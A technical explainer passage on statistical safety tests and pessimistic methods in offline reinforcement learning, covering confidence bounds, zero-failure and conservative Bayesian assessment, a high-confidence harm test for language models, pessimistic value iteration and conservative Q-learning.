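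Thomas and colleagues compared the three bounds on simulated data from a skewed distribution, with samples of 20 to 2,000 and 100,000 repeats. At δ = 0.05, the Bernstein bound never exceeded the true mean. The t bound exceeded it less than 5% of the time in small samples and close to 5% in large ones, while the bootstrap bound exceeded it about 5% of the time throughout. The t bound is conservative here because a sample that includes a rare large return has a high standard deviation as well as a high average, and the high standard deviation lowers the bound.

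A bound that is allowed to err 5% of the time but never does requires more data than necessary. In a synthetic hiring problem, the later study by Thomas and colleagues required an algorithm to keep the gap between two groups' average prediction errors below 0.1. With Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm needed about 500,000 records to return a solution more than half the time. With the t-test, it needed about 1,500, and the error rate was still below 5%. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) likewise calls strict intervals usually too pessimistic and uses normal approximations. In most applications, the practical choice is therefore between an approximate guarantee and none, though the δ stated in an approximate guarantee is only as reliable as the approximation.

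### Why the test set has to stay unseen

If someone tests 100 candidates independently at the 5% level, and each is exactly as good as the baseline, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Even testing two candidates on the same data can raise the chance to as much as 2δ. Splitting the data avoids the problem because only one candidate reaches the test.

Testing all 100 candidates on the full data and dividing δ by 100 would double the margin of a t-test, from about 1.65 standard errors to 3.29. Using a fifth of the data to pick one candidate and the rest to test it widens the margin by only 12%, however many policies the search considers. However, the analyst may miss a good policy by choosing from so little data.

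The protection covers only one use of the test set. An analyst who gets "no solution found" and tries another candidate on the same episodes is again testing many candidates. Thomas and colleagues have a similar problem when they run their method in rounds, using each approved policy to collect data for the next search. They recommend keeping old test episodes, even though earlier results have influenced later candidates, and expect the resulting error to be small compared with the conservatism of the Bernstein bound. Each round also has its own δ, so over ten rounds at 5% the chance of at least one false pass could reach 50%.

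### Bounding harm after a clean record

When the concern is a rate of harm, the test needs an upper bound. The simplest case is a run of independent trials without a single failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives

U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With δ = 0.05, U is close to 3/n. After 300 clean trials, U is just under 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would complete 300 trials without a failure only 4.9% of the time. After ten clean trials, U is 26%. Student's t-test would be dangerous here. With no failures, the standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound on the failure rate would also be zero, even after only ten trials.

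Tests of this kind reject many good systems. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials for the same 1% bound, and the engineer has to choose that plan before testing starts. Suppose they plan 300 trials, see one failure, then run 173 more and pass the system if none of those fail. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% then has a 7.5% chance of passing, because it gets a second attempt.

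### Conservative Bayesian inference

Even with a 5% limit on false passes, the probability that a particular approved system is bad can be much higher than 5%. Suppose 1,000 teams each test one candidate, ten of the candidates are truly better than their baselines, and the test detects half of those ten. It approves five good candidates and up to about 50 of the other 990, so roughly nine in ten approvals could be mistakes. To estimate the probability for a particular system, the analyst needs a prior, which is a judgment made before the test about how likely different failure rates are.

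A standard Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which may be more optimistic than anyone intended. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this risk. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least confidence in the system.

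In a simple case, an assessor is confident to degree θ that a car's rate of fatal crashes per mile is at most ε, perhaps because of a strict design process. They want to show that the rate is at most p, which is larger than ε. After n miles without a fatal crash, the least favorable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate the stated belief allows. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the car is unacceptable but has the best chance of a clean record. Treating miles as independent trials, Bayes' rule gives

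confidence ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

Let p be one fatal crash per 100 million miles and ε one per 10 billion. The zero-failure bound of the previous section requires about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to support p at 95% confidence, regardless of prior beliefs. An assessor who starts with θ = 0.9 reaches 95% after about 75 million miles, and one who starts with θ = 0.1 needs about 520 million. The method is conservative about whatever the assessor's beliefs leave unspecified, but it uses the stated θ without correction, so if θ is too high, the final confidence is too high as well.

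Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles. In the example, 20 million clean miles would raise an assessor's confidence only from 90% (θ = 0.9) to about 92%. Requiring the full evidence before any deployment might therefore mean never deploying. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a staged alternative called confidence bootstrapping. The developer starts with a limited deployment, supported by a conservative lower bound on the probability of no failures in the near future. As safe operation continues, the bound tightens and can support a larger deployment.

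### How much data approval takes

In Mountain Car, Thomas and colleagues set ρ to the estimated value of the initial policy and δ to 0.05. With 50 episodes, no change passed the Bernstein version of the test. Improvements passed with 900 episodes, or with 400 when the search stayed close to the baseline. Some improvements passed the bootstrap version, run in rounds, after as few as 50 episodes. Running in rounds also produced better policies, because each approved policy collected more relevant data. With 200 episodes, the average return on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.6 for a single test using the t or bootstrap bound, compared with 0.7 to 0.86 for repeated rounds. False passes occurred in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the allowed 5%.

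The digital-marketing study in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* is a harder case, because users rarely click on advertisements. Thomas and colleagues used data from the website of a Fortune 50 company to build a simulator, in which a policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times for each user. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one about 0.086, an improvement of 12%. The clipped Bernstein bound exceeded the old policy's value only after about two million episodes, and then narrowly, at 0.077. Three million more episodes raised it to 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million episodes. The test could eventually confirm that the new policy was better, but it established only part of the gain. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that much data, but a hospital usually cannot.

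The diabetes study by Thomas and colleagues used much less data. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and the dose follows a formula:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + meal size / CR

A doctor must set the two constants, CF and CR, for each patient. If the dose is too high, blood sugar can fall dangerously low. The study simulated one adult in software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials of such treatments. The doctor's initial range for the constants included both near-optimal and dangerous settings, and the simulated patient used a random setting from that range each day. The algorithm could keep the whole range or switch to one of 27 smaller ones. It could switch only if a t-test showed, at δ = 0.05, that low blood sugar would not become worse. Because there were only 27 candidates, Thomas and colleagues did not split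 the data. Instead, they divided δ by 28 to cover the 27 lower bounds and the upper bound on the initial range.

In 200 simulated trials, the first approvals came after about a month of data. Approvals became frequent after 100 to 150 days and nearly certain by day 180. No approved range made low blood sugar worse. A standard algorithm that always switched to the range with the highest estimated reward often made it worse, even though its reward function penalized low blood sugar. After about 75 days, at least 95% of that algorithm's choices were safe too, so on this measure the test delayed improvement by one to three months. But a doctor treating a real patient could not have known that the standard algorithm had become safe by then. The result depends partly on a second, imperfect simulation that reduced the noise in the estimates. Without it, the test sometimes approved harmful ranges,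 though in well under 5% of trials.

### Keeping the baseline where the data are unclear

A new policy may be clearly better for some people while the evidence for others is weak. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, let a policy abstain in the unclear cases and use the baseline's choice of treatment instead. They use half the training data to find the policy with the highest estimated value and all the policies that do nearly as well. For each near-best policy, they create a version that abstains wherever that policy disagrees with the best one. On the other half, they select the version with the highest estimated value, counting each abstention as the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus. A larger bonus leads to more abstention. Finally, they fill in the baseline's actions and use a separate test set to compute a lower bound on the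 new policy's improvement in value over the baseline. They approve the policy if this bound is above zero.

A new policy can pass the test more easily if it keeps the baseline's choice in some cases, because cases where the two policies agree add no noise to the estimated difference. Suppose a coin flip assigned one of two treatments to each of 1,000 patients in the test set. For a tenth of patients, a new policy raises the success rate from 35% to 65%, and for everyone else both treatments work half the time, so the overall gain is 0.03. If the new policy switches the treatment for everybody, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045, and the policy passes a test at the 5% level about one time in six. If it switches only the tenth who benefit, the standard error falls to 0.014, and it passes about two times in three.

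Sawarni and colleagues tried five bonuses in simulations, with δ divided by five, and repeated each setting 100 times. Over more than 2,000 runs, their method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 500 records or fewer, directly testing the policy with the highest estimated value worked better. With 1,000 or more, abstention had the highest rate of improvement at every gap they tried between the baseline and the best policy, ahead of that simpler method and two versions of the 2015 test. The approved policies also gained more on average. All the data were synthetic, with only two treatments, so the advantage may not carry over to more complicated decisions.

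### A safety test for language models

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the same two steps to language models. They train one model on human judgments to score how helpful an answer is, and another to score how harmful it is. They then train the language model to be helpful while keeping its average harm score, plus a multiple of the standard deviation, below a threshold. This uncertainty penalty is deliberately larger than the test requires, so that the candidate is likely to pass. For the test, the candidate answers prompts it did not see in training, and the second model scores the answers for harm. The test needs no importance weights because the candidate itself generates the answers. If an upper t bound on the average harm score is above the threshold, the algorithm returns "no solution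 found", and the developer can keep the old model.

With δ = 0.1, a model with 1.5 billion parameters met the safety requirement in all 30 trials. By the zero-failure formula, this puts the failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just within the allowed 10%. That bound overstates the evidence, because the trials resampled the same data and were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the test, so the experiment supports the cautious training but doesn't show that the test can stop an unsafe model.

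In single runs at five thresholds, the new method met all five, while an earlier method without the uncertainty penalty exceeded the two strictest. The penalty did not make the answers less helpful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more helpful than the earlier method's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It rated them more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

The guarantee covers the average score from the cost model, so a model that gives a few very harmful answers can pass if most of its answers score low. The threshold also has no fixed meaning, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons of which answer was more harmful. They left out the earlier method's extra terms, which pushed scores up for harmful answers and down for harmless ones. Adding the same constant to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but could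 change which models pass.

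## The case for planning against a lower bound

A deployment test checks one finished policy, but an analyst can also use lower bounds earlier, to choose the policy. The analyst computes a lower bound on each candidate's value and picks the candidate with the highest bound. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) shows that if every bound holds, the loss from choosing policy π̂ instead of the best policy π*, V(π*) − V(π̂), is at most the amount by which the bound for π* underestimates its value. As with penalized clipped estimates, loose bounds on the other policies do not weaken this guarantee. Useful bounds are harder to compute when a policy makes a long sequence of decisions.

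### Errors that pass from step to step

Importance weighting treats a whole episode as one sample. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show how much data this wastes using an example with one state and two actions. The logging policy picks an action at random, and the target policy always takes the same one. When episodes have 20 steps, only about one in a million matches the target policy at every step, and all the others get a weight of zero. Yet 1,000 episodes contain about 10,000 records of each action, which is plenty to estimate the value of either.

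To use those records, planning methods assume that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. Suppose an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and let V_h(x) be the expected total reward from step h onwards, starting in state x. The Q-value of an action is then

Q_h(x,a) = E[ r + V_{h+1}(x′) ]

where r is the immediate reward and x′ the next state. Value iteration starts at the last step and works backwards. In each state it finds the action with the highest Q-value, and that Q-value becomes the state's value when the algorithm turns to the step before.

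If the Q-values are estimates, every such maximum is subject to the optimizer's curse. In an episode of three successive choices, each like the earlier one among 20 equal options, the estimated total averages about 2.4 successes, although every policy earns 1.5 on average. An overestimate at a late step can also distort an earlier choice by making a little-known state seem worth reaching.

### Three sources of loss

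Jin and colleagues measure the error that each step adds. Write V̂ and Q̂ for the algorithm's estimates, and define

ι_h(x,a) = E[ r + V̂_{h+1}(x′) ] − Q̂_h(x,a)

The expectation uses the true rewards and transitions at step h, but the algorithm's estimate for all later steps. A positive ι means Q̂ is too low.

Now follow the learned policy π̂ through an episode. At each step, its estimated value exceeds its true value by −ι_h plus the expected excess at the next step. Adding up these terms from start to finish gives a total excess of −Σ E_π̂[ι_h], where E_π̂ averages over the states and actions that π̂ produces. The same calculation along the path of π* has one more term, because π* may take actions that don't have the highest estimates. Combining the two gives

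V(π*) − V(π̂) = −Σ E_π̂[ι_h] + Σ E_π*[ι_h] + Σ E_π*[ Q̂_h(x_h, π*) − Q̂_h(x_h, π̂) ]

where Q̂_h(x, π) is the average estimate over the actions that π takes in state x.

The term −Σ E_π̂[ι_h] adds up the overestimates along the learned policy's path, and is the spurious correlation that Jin and colleagues warn about. The term Σ E_π*[ι_h], which they call the intrinsic uncertainty, adds up the underestimates along the best policy's path. It has no selection effect because π* doesn't depend on the data. The remaining sum is the optimization error, which is zero or negative if the algorithm always takes the action with the highest estimate.

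Suppose option A has an average reward of 0.5 over 400 trials and option B has an average of 0.8 over four. A planner that picks the higher average chooses B. If the true values are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, the spurious correlation is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, the intrinsic uncertainty is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the optimization error is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. These add up to 0.1, the expected reward lost by choosing B instead of A.

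### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues remove the spurious correlation by subtracting an uncertainty penalty Γ_h(x,a) from every estimate. They require the penalty to be an "uncertainty quantifier", meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of E[r + V̂_{h+1}(x′)] is within Γ_h(x,a) of the true expectation for all states, actions and steps at once.

The algorithm sets V̂_{H+1} to zero, since no reward follows the last step. It then repeats five operations for h = H, H − 1, and so on down to 1:

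1. Estimate E[r + V̂_{h+1}(x′)] for each state and action. If there are few enough states to list in a table, this is an average over the matching records.
2. Subtract the penalty Γ_h(x,a).
3. Raise any negative score to 0, and lower any score above H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can pay, to that limit. The result is Q̂_h(x,a).
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q̂_h.
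5. Store that action's score as V̂_h(x) and move back one step.

Algorithms that can run new trials often add this kind of uncertainty term instead of subtracting it. For them, an uncertain action is worth trying because the trial will correct an overestimate. Offline reinforcement learning can't make that correction, so it subtracts the term.

In a two-step example, the penalty is 1/√n for n records. The initial choice gives no reward and leads either to a state with options A and B or to a state with one option, C, which has an average of 0.7 over 100 trials. Ordinary value iteration values these states at 0.8 and 0.7, so it chooses the first state and then B, whose average comes from only four trials. With the penalty, A scores 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, B scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and C scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the two states are worth 0.45 and 0.6. The initial choice is also penalized, by 0.05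 for the 404 records that lead to A and B and by 0.1 for the 100 that lead to C. This reduces the scores to 0.40 and 0.50, and the algorithm chooses the state with C.

### Why the loss is at most twice the penalty

The main theorem of Jin and colleagues states that, if Γ is an uncertainty quantifier, then with probability at least 1 − δ

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 Σ E_π*[ Γ_h(x_h, a_h) ]

The proof starts from the event that every estimate is within its penalty Γ_h of the true expectation. Subtracting the penalty then gives a score between 0 and 2Γ_h below the true expectation. Truncation preserves these bounds because the true expectation is never negative, so raising a negative score to 0 cannot put it above the true expectation, and the upper limit never lowers a score. The gap ι_h between the true expectation and the score therefore satisfies 0 ≤ ι_h ≤ 2Γ_h for every state and action. Because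 ι_h is never negative, the spurious correlation is at most zero. The optimization error is also at most zero, so the only term that can be positive is the intrinsic uncertainty, which is at most twice the penalty summed along the path of π*.

The same argument shows that the algorithm's final score, V̂₁, is a lower bound on the value of the policy it returns. The bound holds even though the algorithm chose the policy using the same data, because the condition on Γ covers every state and action in advance. A separate test with importance weights is still worth running because it doesn't assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant.

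In the single choice between A and B, if A is truly better, the theorem limits the loss to 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. This limit depends only on A's 400 trials, not on the results of B's four. If B is truly better, the limit is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. The algorithm chooses A, whose true value could be as low as 0.45 while B's could be as high as 1, so it could lose as much as 0.55.

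The penalty 1/√n keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is too small for a strong guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only a 0.46 probability that both estimates are within that distance of their true values. Raising the probability to 0.95 requires a penalty of about 1.48/√n. A still has the higher lower bound, 0.43 against 0.06, but the limit on the loss if A is best rises to 0.15.

### Data coverage of one good policy

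The theorem's bound includes only the penalties along the path of π*. If that path has three steps with 400 records each, the simple penalty limits the loss to 0.3, whether the log contains one record of every other action or a million. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property because the guarantee adapts to the best policy's path even though nobody knows that path in advance.

Many earlier guarantees required uniform coverage, which means that the logging policy has some chance of producing every state and action that any policy could reach. With 1,000 reachable states and ten actions, the rarest combination appears in at most one in 10,000 records at each step, and the guarantee depends on that combination. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) compares this with single-policy coverage, a much weaker condition that requires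 only that the logging policy sometimes produces the states and actions of one best policy.

The proof doesn't rely on π* being the best policy, so the same inequality holds for any other policy. If B is the better option, the learned policy is still at most 0.1 worse than A. The result is therefore useful as long as the data covers a good policy, even if it doesn't cover the best one. The learned policy can also do much better than the logging policy, because poor actions in the log do no harm as long as the log also contains enough good ones.

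If the log never includes some of the best policy's actions, part of the loss remains however much data the analyst collects. Yin and Wang give the example of a clumsy doctor who uses only one treatment. They bound this permanent loss by summing, over the steps, the probability that the best policy has already left the region the log covers. Suppose the best policy takes an unlogged action at the first of ten steps in 10% of episodes. The permanent loss can then be as large as 1, out of a maximum total reward of 10.

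Unlike importance weighting, pessimistic value iteration doesn't need the logging probabilities, and it allows the people who collect the data to change how they act as they go. But the recorded states have to be complete. If doctors act on a symptom they don't record, and the symptom also affects the outcome, the error in the estimates can exceed any penalty based on the number of records.

### How large the penalty has to be

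With H steps, r + V̂_{h+1} can be as large as H, so applying Hoeffding's inequality directly gives a penalty of about H/√n. Yin and Wang call this crude. They replace H with the observed standard deviation of r + V̂_{h+1} and add a smaller term of about H/n, much as the empirical Bernstein bound does for a deployment test. With ten steps, 400 records and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.075, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the worst case, the smaller penalty reduces the data needed for a given accuracy by a factor of H. The saving is larger if the rewards and transitions are deterministic, since the standard deviation is then zero.

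Counting records is no help when almost every state in the log is new. For such problems, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, φ(x,a). They estimate the Q-values by regression and use the penalty

Γ_h(x,a) = β · √( φ(x,a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(x,a) )

Here Λ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over the records at step h, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The penalty is large if the log contains few records with similar features. In a table, where each state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty is roughly β/√n, where n is the number of records for that pair at step h.

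The guarantee requires β to be about dH times a constant and the square root of a logarithm. For a table with ten combinations of state and action and ten steps, β is 100 even if the constant and the logarithm are both one, and the limit on the loss is 2,000/√n. That limit drops below the maximum reward of 10 only when the log has more than 40,000 records of each action on the best path.

Part of this size comes from using the data twice. The estimate at step h relies on V̂_{h+1}, whose errors are not independent of the data at step h because both come from the same episodes. Jin and colleagues therefore prove the bound for every value function the algorithm might have produced. They also give a version that uses separate episodes for each step, which reduces the factor d in β to √d but leaves each step with only 1/H of the data. Splitting the data helps if there are fewer steps than features.

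### Bounding a whole policy at once

Penalizing each state and action separately can make the lower bound needlessly low, because the separate worst cases may be impossible together. Suppose a treatment raises the success rate from 0.5 by an unknown amount for half of patients and lowers it from 0.5 by the same amount for the other half. The data show the amount is between 0 and 0.2. If an analyst bounds the two groups separately, the rates are at least 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.4. But the first rate requires an amount of 0 and the second requires 0.2, and any single amount gives an average of exactly 0.5.

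Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by bounding the value of a whole policy from the starting state x₀. They discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. For each policy π, they begin with a class of possible Q-functions and keep those that nearly satisfy

f(x,a) = E[ r + γ f(x′, π) ]

on the logged data. The set that remains is F_π. The lower bound on π is the smallest starting value in this set, and the method selects the policy for which that bound is highest:

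π̂ = argmax_π min_{f ∈ F_π} f(x₀, π)

To decide which functions to keep, Xie and colleagues compute the squared difference between f(x,a) and r + γ f(x′, π). They then subtract the smallest squared error any function in the class achieves against the same targets. Without the subtraction, randomness in rewards and next states would inflate even the correct function's error.

Suppose that, for every policy π, F_π contains π's true Q-function. Then π's value is at most the largest starting value in F_π, and π̂'s value is at least its own lower bound. Because π̂ has the highest lower bound of any policy, its bound is at least as high as π's, which is the smallest starting value in F_π. So π̂ can be worse than π by at most the difference between the largest and smallest starting values in F_π. This difference is small when the data cover π, because functions that fit the data there must nearly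 agree. The data always cover the policy that logged them, so with enough data π̂ can be only slightly worse than that policy.

This version also needs a weaker assumption. The class of Q-functions must be closed under the Bellman equation, meaning that computing the right-hand side above from any function in the class gives another function in the class. That condition alone is not enough for methods that penalize every state and action, because the penalties usually produce functions outside the class. In linear problems with few actions, Xie and colleagues' method needs fewer records than pessimistic value iteration by a factor of d.

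The drawback is that comparing the lower bounds of all policies is computationally infeasible. The practical algorithm instead alternates between evaluating the current policy pessimistically and shifting it slightly towards actions with higher estimates. With n as the amount of data, its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5) in general and n^(−1/3) in linear problems, which is slower than the n^(−1/2) of the full search. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data in general and eight times as much in linear problems, compared with four times for the full search.

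Bounding whole policies doesn't always beat separate bounds. Li and colleagues study single decisions with linear rewards, where the method of Xie and colleagues amounts to considering every set of coefficients in an ellipsoid around the usual estimate. They show that using a box instead of the ellipsoid gives guarantees at least as good, up to logarithmic factors. When each option has its own coefficient, the box gives each option its own interval, so all the worst cases can be true together and the rule is to pick the option with the highest lower bound. With 100 options, the guaranteed limit on the loss is ten times larger for the ellipsoid than for the box. The advantage of bounding whole policies comes from problems where the values of different states depend on shared unknowns, as in the example with two groups of patients.

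### What "minimax optimal" means

A method is minimax optimal for a given class of problems if no other method has a smaller worst-case loss over that class. Researchers usually ignore constant factors, and often logarithmic factors too.

Proving such a claim requires a limit that applies to every method, which Jin and colleagues derive from pairs of problems that are hard to distinguish using the data. Suppose an initial action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at each of the nine remaining steps or to a state that gives none. One of two actions reaches the rewarding state with probability 0.55 and the other with probability 0.5, and the log has 100 trials of each. The two versions of the problem differ in which action is better. Any rule for choosing between the actions will pick the worse one at least about 24% of the time in at least one version. Each mistake reduces the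 expected total reward by 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so the average loss in that version is at least about 0.11.

Their theorem says that for any algorithm there is a linear problem and a dataset on which the expected ratio of the loss to

Σ E_π*[ √( φᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ ) ]

is at least a fixed constant. The upper limit for pessimistic value iteration is the same sum multiplied by 2β. Jin and colleagues therefore call the method minimax optimal "up to multiplicative factors of the dimension and horizon". With ten features and ten steps, those factors come to about 100.

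Later results are tighter. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* is one of several recent works that survey them, and

 this 2026 paper lists tables, linear models and general function classes among the settings where pessimism achieves the optimal rate. For a table with S states and discounted rewards, *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) gives the optimal number of records, ignoring logarithms, as

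S · C* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

Here ε is the loss the analyst will accept. C* is a capped version of the largest ratio, for any state-action pair, of how often the best policy produces the pair to how often it appears in the log. With 60 states, C* = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, where the largest possible loss is 10, the formula gives about 120,000 records.

These statements concern the hardest problems in a class, and an ordinary problem may need far less data. Yin and Wang therefore also derive a lower limit for each individual problem by comparing it with the most troublesome alternative that could be mistaken for it given the data. Their algorithm's loss has nearly the same form as this limit, but the two differ by a factor that depends on the number of steps and the rarest logged action.

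Minimax optimality also doesn't show that pessimism is necessary, because a neutral method might achieve the same rate, and researchers dispute how often one does. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) studies an objective that penalizes departures from a reference policy, with a parameter called the temperature setting the size of the penalty. When the temperature is at least 1.4 times the number of steps, a pessimistic form of value iteration achieves the minimax rate up to logarithms, but the paper leaves open whether pessimism is needed at large temperatures.

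## The case for conservative Q-learning

Pessimistic value iteration computes its penalty from the number of matching records or from known features. For a robot that acts on camera images, the analyst has neither, because no two images are the same and a neural network has to learn the features. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the network's training loss that lowers the Q-values of actions that are more common under the learned policy than in the log. This method doesn't require measuring uncertainty.

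### Why a network overrates actions it has not seen

In deep Q-learning, a neural network takes a state x and an action a and returns an estimate Q(x,a). Training moves that estimate towards a target,

y = r + γ Q(x′, a′)

where γ is the discount per step and a′ is an action the learned policy would take in the recorded next state x′. The pair (x,a) comes from the log, so a recorded outcome can correct its estimate. The pair (x′,a′) may appear nowhere in the log, and then the target rests on the network's guess. A policy trained to pick the highest Q-value favors guesses that are too high, so the optimizer's curse enters the target.

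These errors can also compound. Suppose a state always leads back to itself, the recorded action gives a reward of 1 each time, and γ is 0.99, so the true value is 100. If the network's estimate for some unseen action stays 0.5% above its estimate for the recorded one, the recorded action's estimate settles at 198. With a gap of 2%, it rises with every round of updates without limit, because 0.99 × 1.02 is more than one.

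Without new trials to correct them, such errors persist even if the log is large. Kumar and colleagues trained an earlier method, BEAR, on the log of an expert policy for a simulated one-legged robot. BEAR keeps the learned policy close to the logged actions but doesn't constrain the Q-values. The highest Q-value among a set of random actions exceeded the Q-values of the logged expert actions. This gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse.

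Training never evaluates the network on unseen states, because the next state x′ always comes from the log. The trained policy may still reach new states when deployed, and lowering the values of unusual actions helps there only indirectly.

### The loss, term by term

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, chooses Q to minimize

α · ( E_{x∼D, a∼π}[Q(x,a)] − E_{(x,a)∼D}[Q(x,a)] ) + ½ · E_D[ (Q(x,a) − y)² ]

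D is the log, π is the learned policy, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The first expectation is the average Q-value of the actions π would take in the logged states, and minimizing the loss pushes those values down. The second is the average Q-value of the logged actions, which minimizing the loss pushes up because the term is subtracted. The squared term fits the recorded rewards, with y computed from an earlier copy of the network.

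With a table instead of a network, one can solve for the minimum. Write β(a|x) for the logging policy's probability of action a (μ in the earlier formulas). Action a contributes α(π − β)Q + ½β(Q − y)² to the loss in state x, and setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(x,a) = y − α · ( π(a|x)/β(a|x) − 1 )

Actions whose importance weight π/β is above one lose value, and those whose weight is below one gain up to α.

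This penalty depends on an action's share of the log, not on the number of records. An action that makes up 1% of the log gets the same penalty whether the log has a thousand records or a million, unless the analyst lowers α. The penalty in pessimistic value iteration shrinks on its own as records accumulate. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant of CQL whose penalty also shrinks, because it gives the squared error more weight in larger logs.

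The main practical version of conservative Q-learning replaces the first expectation with log Σₐ exp Q(x,a), which pushes down hardest on the actions with the highest current Q-values. The penalty for one record is then log Σₐ exp Q(x,a) minus the Q-value of the logged action. This equals the negative log-probability of the logged action under a policy that picks actions in proportion to exp(Q). Imitation learning minimizes the same quantity, so α sets the balance between imitating the logged actions and pursuing reward.

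### A bound at every action or on the average

Kumar and colleagues first analyze the loss without the push-up term, where the solution is Q = y − α · π/β and no action gains value. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every logged state and every action satisfies

Q̂(x,a) ≤ Q^π(x,a) − α · Σ γᵗ E[wₜ] + Σ γᵗ E[eₜ]

Each sum runs over the current step and all later ones. The importance weight at step t is wₜ, and eₜ is the most that chance in the log could add to the estimate. eₜ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of matching records. If α is large enough for the first sum to outweigh the second, every individual Q-value is a lower bound.

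The second theorem covers the full loss and promises less. It concerns V̂(x), the average of the Q-values over the actions π would take:

V̂(x) ≤ V^π(x) − α · Σ γᵗ E[D(xₜ)] + Σ γᵗ E[eₜ]

where D(x) = Σₐ π(a|x) · ( π(a|x)/β(a|x) − 1 ). D is the variance of the importance weights in state x. It is zero when π matches the logging policy and positive otherwise, so for large enough α the average is too low even though some of the values in it may be too high.

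A single decision with two actions shows the difference. The logging policy takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the learned policy takes each half the time, their true rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, and α is 0.1. Suppose the log is large enough to give both rewards exactly. Then

Q(1) = 0.5 − 0.1 × (0.5/0.9 − 1) = 0.544

Q(2) = 0.6 − 0.1 × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 0.2

The estimate for the first action, 0.544, is 0.044 too high. The learned policy's average estimate is 0.372, below its true value of 0.55. An analyst can therefore use 0.372 as a cautious estimate of the policy's value, but not 0.544 as a cautious estimate of the first action's value. The estimates also rank the first action above the second, although the second is better.

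Without the push-up term, the two values would be 0.444 and 0.1, and the average 0.272. Both actions would then have valid lower bounds, but with a further 0.1 of pessimism. Over a long sequence of decisions, the extra pessimism accumulates to α/(1 − γ), which is 10 when α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99.

The push-up term has to use the action frequencies in the log. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any other choice, the bound fails for some policy. If the term pushed up both actions equally in this example, a policy that chose them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 would have an estimated value of 0.574 and a true value of 0.53.

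### What the theorems require

The formulas divide by β, so the theorems assume that the log contains every action the learned policy might take in each logged state. This excludes the unrecorded actions that motivated the method. For such an action the squared term disappears, so in a table nothing would stop its value from falling without limit. Analysts can impose a floor, and a network also ties the values of similar actions together. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and to some networks, using an approximation for the networks that treats each training step as linear. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

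The penalty weight α also has to be large enough to cover the noise. D is 1.78 in the example, so if noise could raise the policy's estimated reward by 0.1, α would have to be at least 0.1/1.78, or 0.056. The closer the policy is to the logging policy, the smaller D is and the larger α has to be for the same amount of noise. For the logging policy itself, no α is enough, because the penalty averages to zero and the estimate is the neutral average of the log.

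A further theorem addresses changes in the policy during training. The values 0.544 and 0.2 are right for a policy that takes each action half the time. If the policy switches to always taking the first action, its estimated value is 0.544 but its true value is 0.5, so the estimate is no longer a lower bound. Recomputing the values for the new policy gives 0.489 and 0.7, so the second action now looks better. If the policy switches to that action, the recomputed values are 0.6 and −0.3, and the first action looks better again. A policy that always took the action with the higher value would switch back and forth forever.

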